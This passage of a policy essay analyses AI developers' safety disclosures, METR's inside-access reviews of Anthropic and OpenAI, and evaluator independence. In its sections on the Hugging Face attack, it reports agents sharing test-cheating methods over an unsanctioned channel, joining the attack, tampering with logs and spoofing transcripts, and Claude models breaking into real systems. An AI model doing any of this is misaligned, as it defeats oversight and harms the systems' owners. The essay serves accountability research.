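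Milgrom also considers buyers who can absorb only a limited number of results. The salesman then shows them the best ones, and the buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst result they saw. A system card hundreds of pages long puts most readers in this position even if it leaves nothing out, because few will read past the executive summary.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

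The most important assumption here is that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom noted that the argument changes if buyers can't verify how many results the seller holds, but did not pursue that case. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

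A simple model shows how much this protects a firm with unfavorable evidence. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each firm has a probability *p* of holding evidence of its quality, where *p* doesn't depend on that quality. A firm without evidence can't prove that it has none. Firms with evidence publish it if their quality is above some level *T* and stay silent if it is below.

The silent group therefore contains two kinds of firm. Those without evidence make up a share 1 − *p* of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2. Those hiding poor evidence make up a share *pT* and have an average quality of *T*/2. The average quality of the whole silent group is

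[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pT*].

A firm exactly at *T* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If silence paid better, firms slightly above *T* would also stay silent, and if it paid worse, firms slightly below *T* would publish. *T* must therefore equal the average quality of the silent group. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

*pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

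and the positive solution simplifies to

*T* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)].

At *p* = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.41, so a firm with evidence that its quality is 0.3 can stay silent and readers will estimate its quality at about 0.41. At *p* = 0.9 the threshold falls to about 0.24, because readers have more reason to suspect that a silent firm is hiding evidence. The share of silent firms that are doing so rises from about 29% to about 68%. The threshold reaches zero, which restores full unravelling, only when every firm is sure to hold evidence.

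### What a duty to mention the test would change

California's "extent" clause bears on the assumption that Dye questioned, because when a developer states that outsiders tested its model, readers know that some evidence exists. If the report omits the result, they have good reason to suspect that it was bad. In the simple model, *p* is 1 for this developer, and it should publish even a poor result to avoid looking worse than it is.

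The same duty also helps a developer that had no tests. When *p* was 0.5, readers grouped it with firms hiding bad news and rated it 0.41. Once it can truthfully report that no outsider tested its model, they should rate it at the average, 0.5. That rating is fair if firms obtain evidence by chance, as in Dye's model, but AI developers decide whether to commission a test.

This gives a developer a reason to avoid tests that are likely to go badly. The model in the earlier example has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so if customers and regulators will tolerate anything up to 25%, the developer can release it untested. If the developer commissions one honest test and has to publish the result, it runs a 24% risk of an alarm, which would raise the chance of danger to 67% and probably stop the release. A clean result would gain it little. If its internal work has led it to estimate a 60% chance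 of danger, the risk of an alarm rises to 52%.

The calculation reverses if customers and regulators tolerate only 10%. The developer then needs a clean result to release the model, so it will want the test. The clause can therefore encourage testing only if people treat an untested model as unacceptable, which the clause does not require.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this problem for consumer products. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay for research into how much harm its product causes. When disclosure is voluntary, firms do more research because they can keep bad results to themselves. When disclosure is mandatory, consumers learn everything the firms know, but the firms know less. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news revealed under voluntary disclosure outweighs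 the bad news that firms hide.

Their result is a serious warning, but it applies imperfectly to catastrophic risk. In their model, only consumers are harmed, and they can protect themselves by not buying the product. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm millions of people who never used the AI model, so hiding bad news is much more harmful than their comparison accounts for.

Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate how much research firms do. In practice, testing rules have gaps. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A rule such as the European code's requirement for outside evaluation removes most of a developer's freedom not to test, though the developer may still have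 some choice over what the outside evaluators test.

### A duty to list every test

A stronger disclosure rule would require developers to list every outside test they commissioned, including those they stopped early or would prefer not to disclose. The list would help readers even if developers didn't have to publish the results. If a developer listed three tests but published only one clean result, a suspicious reader would assume the other two raised alarms and put the chance of danger at 78%. A developer with two clean results would therefore publish both to bring the figure down to 9%, and one with three would publish all three.

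The list would also make extra tests riskier for the developer. Suppose it has one clean result, which puts the chance of danger at 5.3%, and is considering a second test. If it can keep the test secret, it risks only the fee. It can publish a clean result, which would lower a trusting reader's estimate to 1.2%, or withhold an alarm, which would leave the estimate at 5.3%. If it has to list the test and the test raises an alarm, readers will learn of the alarm or guess it, and their estimate will rise to 31%.

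In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) study almost the same choice in a model of bond ratings. An issuer can buy ratings from two agencies, one after the other, and decide which to publish. If investors can see which ratings the issuer bought, unravelling occurs and the issuer publishes them all. If they can't, the issuer may buy a second rating and hide it if it is low. Investors allow for this by paying less, so they aren't fooled on average, but they still fund some bad projects because they can't tell which issuers are hiding a low rating.

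Secret purchases also hurt issuers, because nobody can check a good issuer's promise not to shop around. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that issuers should have to disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it.

Developers could get around a list of commissioned tests in several ways. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that the parties have some discretion over what counts as a rating and what is only a preliminary assessment. An AI developer could likewise call an unwelcome test an informal trial. It could also run similar tests internally and invite outsiders only when the results looked good, or ask several testers about their methods and hire the one whose methods were easiest. In these last two cases, the list would be accurate but would not show how the developer had chosen which tests to commission.

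The study of bond shopping also found that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Unless the law required it to update the list, a developer could do the same by commissioning its most demanding test after release.

A list would not make developers more willing to test. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe an earlier model, by Matthews and Postlewaite, in which testing is free. Every seller tests and publishes when there is no disclosure rule, but some prefer not to test under a strict rule, because buyers can then believe that a seller who publishes nothing has no results. Listing therefore works best for developers that already need some outside testing to satisfy a law, a customer or their own framework.

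### Whether readers notice what is missing

All these arguments for disclosure depend on readers being suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender revealed.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Unravelling failed even though senders could have disclosed the information, because they correctly judged that silence would benefit them.

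Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and readers of AI safety reports rarely get any. A model with a hidden dangerous ability may never cause a disaster, in which case nobody learns that the missing test result was bad. Professional readers may do better, since investors in the bond study demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. But bond investors can compare thousands of past ratings with defaults, while there have been only a few dozen frontier models and no comparable record of catastrophes.

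Even a minority of trusting readers can protect a firm that stays silent. Suppose every firm is known to hold evidence, but half of its readers assume a silent firm is of average quality, 0.5, while the other half correctly work out the average quality of silent firms. If each firm cares about its readers' average opinion, firms with quality below one third will stay silent. If only a fifth of readers are so trusting, firms below one sixth will still stay silent.

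Companies sometimes publish bad news even when these models predict silence. Smith notes that managers issue unfavourable forecasts more often than the theory can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Similar motives might explain why OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol's unusual rate of cheating in its system card. A law can't rely on those motives when a developer has the most to hide. If the law requires the results of every listed test as well as the list, readers don't have to infer results from a developer's silence. California's July 2025 text would have required both for assessors under contract.

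## What reviewers with inside access found beyond the public reports

Readers of a developer's safety report can usually only guess what it leaves out. Several times in 2026, METR saw unpublished material from Anthropic or OpenAI and then published its own conclusions. Comparing those conclusions with the companies' public accounts gives some direct evidence of what outsiders miss.

### Agreement for different reasons

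Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report arguing that catastrophic risk from its models is low. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, using some non-public material.

METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

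The miscounted answer was a small mistake, but someone who read only Anthropic's summary of the survey would have had little chance of spotting it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Raising this objection required no confidential data, and by November it had become their main disagreement.

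The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues concerned a different danger, that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal August report, so they could judge the company's argument but not the data behind it.

In that report Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in most of the cases it considered. Jurkovic and colleagues found the models' limited abilities the most persuasive reason. That reason will become weaker as models improve, whereas good safeguards or sound training might keep working. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know that this judgment might soon no longer apply.

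The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public report, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public could read all of it, though not the examples. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

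### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic also said that AI was speeding up the company's own research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

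The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it matched the company's best guess. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats the acceleration as a warning sign once it reaches a doubling. A ban on misleading statements, like California's, would probably not cover a sentence like this, because it was literally true and the company could defend it as its honest estimate.

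METR concluded in its review of this part of the report that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. It thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold but still agreed that the risk was low. These judgments are consistent because companies set such thresholds to give themselves time to act before the danger arrives.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR based that review on a much larger investigation, which it published the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's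 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try them, so it had to trust Anthropic's measurements.

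METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

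According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased internal models made that view hard to sustain, although they raised the estimate only from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz, who had followed the public evidence closely, made only minor updates to his views. He was surprised that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

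Inside access helped more in explaining why scores are rising faster. Outsiders can see the acceleration, but it could come from more chips, more staff or the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews did not settle the question. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that staff now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each would have taken a day or two to code.

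In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure would have badly misled the public on its own, but METR could put it in context because it also had the benchmark data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear goals and gradable results. A factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. The range is so wide that even reviewers who had seen the private data could not tell whether the company was above or below a factor of two.

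### What the redactions cost readers

According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence and said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The published AECI analysis alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's pace has barely changed or nearly tripled. METR believes it has roughly doubled, based partly on evidence that outsiders can't assess. Outsiders are even less able to check METR's forecast. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check whether METR properly considered the possibility that a shortage of chips or good ideas will soon slow the company.

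METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted its post, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence, because readers know that the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it. They therefore need not assume the worst, which they should do when a developer hides a test result. They still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR said the redactions left them relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

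Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is strong on this subject, because the facts a scientist would need to check METR's estimate of the acceleration may be the same ones a rival would use to catch up. Cotra wants reviewers to publish their evidence partly so that companies can learn from one another's safety practices and outside scientists can tell good reviewers from lenient ones. Details of how a company monitors its models could serve both aims with little harm.

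Other METR reviews show that inside access does not always lead to heavy redaction. In March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and judged that readers lost little without them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

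Many people probably saw only a single number from the November assessment. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, put Anthropic's pace at about twice that of a year ago, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks or the range of uncertainty. Readers who stopped there would not have seen a fuller evidence section, but other experts could have used it to challenge the number on their behalf.

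### After the Hugging Face attack

METR's August investigation at OpenAI began with a known failure, the July attack on Hugging Face. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the technology news site The Decoder reported that METR was urging companies to log such incidents systematically. METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

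Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's account of the terms. The investigators wanted to know how the agents had behaved, reasoned and cooperated, and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), who took part, writes in a piece with the same title that OpenAI had defined that week as the scope of the incident.

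The investigators found that agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to share ways of cheating on a security test, and that many had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. They had also tried to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that some of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Reviewers therefore need more than access to raw records if the AI systems under investigation can alter them.

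OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR said so. Cotra, another of the investigators, thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could, although METR had not published its prompts or code. Because readers could check the reasoning themselves, the public got more in this respect from six days at OpenAI than from eleven weeks at Anthropic. But METR's team looked closely at only one episode, while California's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

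Sharing records with an outsider can also expose problems before the outsider has read them. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that the company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

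### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. It argues that public transparency is not enough on its own, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as reviewers see more of the company and take less on trust. Three METR staff are among the paper's many authors, so METR is not a neutral judge of the scale, though the paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

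| Level | What reviewers see | What confidence follows | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions about that system, if the company's information is right | The peak of practice in January 2026; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Conclusions about the company that depend less on its own statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
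| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Higher confidence, but reviewers cannot rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving them | Reviewers can rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

Non-public information could include a model's internal workings, details of its training, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine information security and how a company makes safety decisions. An audit of one model can miss risks that arise from how the company uses it internally.

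METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September fits AAL-1, because it concerned one model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The October review is harder to place. It covered monitoring and safeguards across the company, which is broad enough for AAL-2, but the reviewers had only Anthropic's written account. It merits AAL-1 at most, because its broad scope does not make up for relying entirely on the company.

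The OpenAI investigation team, by contrast, worked on site with original records, which is closer to AAL-2, but studied a single incident within dates the company had set. The investigation supports fairly confident conclusions about those agents in that week, but weak ones about OpenAI's safety as a whole.

The November assessment comes closest to AAL-2. METR compared several kinds of internal data, interviewed staff, and reached conclusions about Anthropic that differed from the company's public position. But it set out to investigate only the pace of research, not Anthropic's information security or its defences against misuse. METR also could not rule out that Anthropic had withheld or altered data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but reviewers would need AAL-4 to rule it out.

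### What voluntary reviews can show

Anthropic and OpenAI invited METR in, so the reviews show what a capable outsider can learn from a company willing to open its records, but they are weak evidence of what a law would achieve. A law could cover developers that would never invite a reviewer, and they may well have more to hide. But a company forced to cooperate might hand over the minimum and have its lawyers argue about every request. Illinois's auditors will have an express right only to documents, so some may see less than METR did.

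METR also carried out all of these reviews, which makes it hard to separate the effect of access from that of METR's skill. Its work on Anthropic in the autumn allows a rough comparison. In September, METR briefly evaluated Mythos 5.1 and reached findings that Anthropic could call "consistent" with its own assessment. Two months later, with extensive internal data, METR thought it plausible that even the models of mid-July had crossed the company's warning threshold. Since the evaluator and the company were the same, this suggests that access mattered. But the first review covered the abilities of one model and the second covered the pace of a whole company, so access may explain only part of the change.

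The public learned of these disagreements only because METR could publish. Had METR reported only to a committee of Anthropic's board, as the auditors under the White House accord apparently will, outsiders would still have only the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". Publication also brought the findings on OpenAI to Congress. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gave a subcommittee METR's account of the Hugging Face attack five weeks after the investigation appeared. The agreement with Anthropic gave METR the right to reveal that the company had redacted METR's work. A less insistent reviewer might have signed without that right, and readers would then have seen the same conclusion in November, with no sign that most of the best evidence was missing.

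## Whether outside testers of AI models are independent

Terms like the one that let METR reveal Anthropic's redactions affect how far readers can rely on an outside tester. These terms vary between testers, and even between reports by the same tester.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. Evaluators also need to be able to run and repeat the tests themselves over time.

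Nobody can observe undue influence directly, but six things that might cause it are easier to check:

- who pays the tester
- who owns shares in the developer or the tester
- who chooses the tester and can drop it
- who controls access to the model
- who approves publication
- where the tester's staff used to work, and where they hope to work next

### METR

METR is funded by donations, and it names supporters such as The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Even with these restrictions, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments over six months in August 2026.

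METR accepts free use of models from the companies it assesses, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Adan and colleagues regard credits for free use as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them, whereas the evaluator controls a grant for as long as it lasts. METR could probably afford to pay for public models, but it could not use donations to buy access to unreleased ones.

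METR's publication terms have changed a great deal since 2023, when it ran its first tests, on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes those tests as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement and says that nobody should consider them audits.

| Work | What the developer could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep the findings private | Nothing without permission; it had no right to disclose findings outside the companies |
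| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Redact or anonymise its private information, or leave the project unannounced | Publish the report without the companies' approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review the report, and block conclusions that depended on private information | Publish freely whatever depended only on public information |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any private information | Reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

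These terms have not improved steadily. OpenAI took part in the Frontier Risk Report with no right to approve it, but it did have that right over METR's next report on an OpenAI model. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's embedded team under the October arrangement. Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

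METR disclosed that companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public notice, but by design readers cannot know whether any did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all appear in the report. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because METR found something alarming, the public would have seen the same four names.

METR's staff also have personal ties to the companies. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI. When she left, she signed a release with a non-disparagement clause, which more recent legal advice suggests is probably unenforceable. She later sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some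 of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR considers whether a sensible outsider who knew every detail of its staff's conflicts would trust the assessment much less (quoted in Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). The test is reasonable, but its weakness is that METR makes this judgment itself.

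### Testers that charge for their work

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations that commission its evaluations to pay a market rate. Under Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the payment can't depend on the outcome. Apollo also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in one of these organisations must stay out of its evaluation.

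These rules deal well with payment and share ownership, but Apollo's published summary of its policy leaves out two other important facts: whether a client may review or block a report before publication, and how much of Apollo's income comes from any one developer. Losing a client would be much harder for a firm with two clients than for a firm with twenty.

Ownership can also connect a tester to a developer's rival. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The link is subtler when an investor owns shares in both the tester and the developer. Irregular, the security laboratory that tests OpenAI's models, announced $80 million in funding in September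 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. Neither case shows that the investor controls the tester's work, but a reader would want to know about both.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team meets the financial criterion, but it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, which is a kind of operational dependence. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is too large to depend on Anthropic for income. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, which these criteria do not clearly exclude.

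### Government institutes

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded, so they don't depend on clients for income, but they still need developers' cooperation. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, and Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

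Governments also have economic interests in AI companies. The UK signed a partnership with OpenAI in July 2025 that covered possible investment in British data centres and cooperation with UK AISI. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, says that evaluation should help build trust and "support confident adoption". An institute with that aim might hesitate to publish a finding that would discourage businesses from adopting AI, though no public evidence shows that this has happened.

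Testers who work without a developer's consent mostly test Chinese models, which are often available for anyone to download and run. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models this way, and CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek. These tests are free of pressure from the developer. But CAISI is a US government body and has a reason to judge a foreign competitor harshly, which could bias its findings against the developer.

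Institutes can also depend on one another. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint tests by the international network, the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the 2025 test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the public record does not show Kenya running any model. Kenya may therefore have been unable to repeat the tests or check the results itself.

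Outside testers named in the same system card may have links with one another. For example, UK AISI is one of METR's funders and partners. Agreement between their findings is still useful when they use different methods, as they usually do.

### Time, access and goodwill

Developers can limit a test without trying to change its conclusion. A short test, for example, leads to weaker findings even if the tester is honest. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. METR's more recent tests have often been short too. It had about ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before sending OpenAI a draft.

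The best evidence of pressure on the content of a report comes from METR. It said in the Frontier Risk Report that its dependence on "strong working relationships with companies" had affected the project's design and smaller decisions. METR let companies leave the project without an announcement, set a relatively high bar for challenging their redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. In some cases it also held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

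METR attributed these omissions partly to its relationships, so it may have applied a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim would otherwise be normal editing. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures.

Confidentiality also limits what testers say outside their reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says staff should rely only on public information when they comment on AI companies. Staff may say that METR found one company's model did better than another's on general autonomy tasks. Except in official communication, they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a particular ability, because listeners might guess that METR had seen unreleased models. These rules are reasonable for people who handle secrets, but they mean that outsiders can conclude little from a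 METR employee's failure to criticise a company in public.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a tester's independence concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract with OpenAI barred it from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

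Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. After a contributor's complaint spread in January 2025, Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. OpenAI did not have the solutions to a separate set of problems that Epoch was holding back for independent checks.

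Epoch AI is now much more open about its clients. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI's support for FrontierMath and two further OpenAI projects in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, which would cover both facts it concealed in 2024. The page gives the years of these contracts but not their value, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

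According to the page, Epoch also has a financial interest that does not come from its clients. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would give it more money when its work matters most. These investments could therefore rise in value if Epoch's findings encouraged optimism about AI. Any one benchmark score would have a tiny effect on a diversified portfolio, but Epoch is right to disclose the holding.

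### How much evidence there is of biased findings

The FrontierMath dispute established that Epoch had a conflict of interest and concealed it, but not that anyone had inflated o3's score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and had tested a different version of the model on a different set of problems. Still, a tester serving its funder's interests would not be expected to publish a much lower score than the funder had announced.

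Most of the other evidence also concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman describes one researcher who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to the GPT-4o system card and later co-wrote an outside evaluation that covered GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. A reader could reasonably trust these evaluations less, but none of these cases shows that a tie changed a result.

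METR has also published findings unfavorable to the companies it tests. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR staff also found new weaknesses in the systems that two companies use to monitor their own AI agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. These examples show that METR doesn't simply repeat what companies want, but they don't rule out a milder bias, because nobody knows how harsh a tester with no ties to the companies would have been.

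The donors' influence could also bias findings in either direction. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many evaluators, which might favour lenient findings. But Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Those ties might favour alarming findings.

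Detecting bias would require testers with different ties to run the same test on the same model. METR's record doesn't allow this comparison, because it tested American models with their developers' involvement and Chinese models without it. Any difference in the results could come from the developers' involvement or from the models themselves. There is therefore very little public evidence of biased findings, but few people have been able to look for it.

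### Two hard cases

Outside testers can have a reason to go easy on a developer whether or not they are paid. For example, a firm that charges a developer $500,000 for a test could lose future work over a harsh report, even if its contract lets it publish anything it finds. A nonprofit that tests the same model for free could be denied the permission it needs to test the next one.

The size of the threat depends on the tester's other options. If the developer provides only 5% of the firm's income, the firm can survive a quarrel. The nonprofit can turn to only a handful of other frontier developers, and its donors may be giving because it gets inside access. Some testers depend less on developers. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat", because Redwood can do most of its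 work without them.

The right to publish helps because it lets readers examine the evidence and criticise a lenient report. But readers still won't learn from the report about a damaging problem that the tester chose not to look for or chose to leave out of the draft. Both testers face the same temptation to do this, and only concern for their reputation with other readers discourages them.

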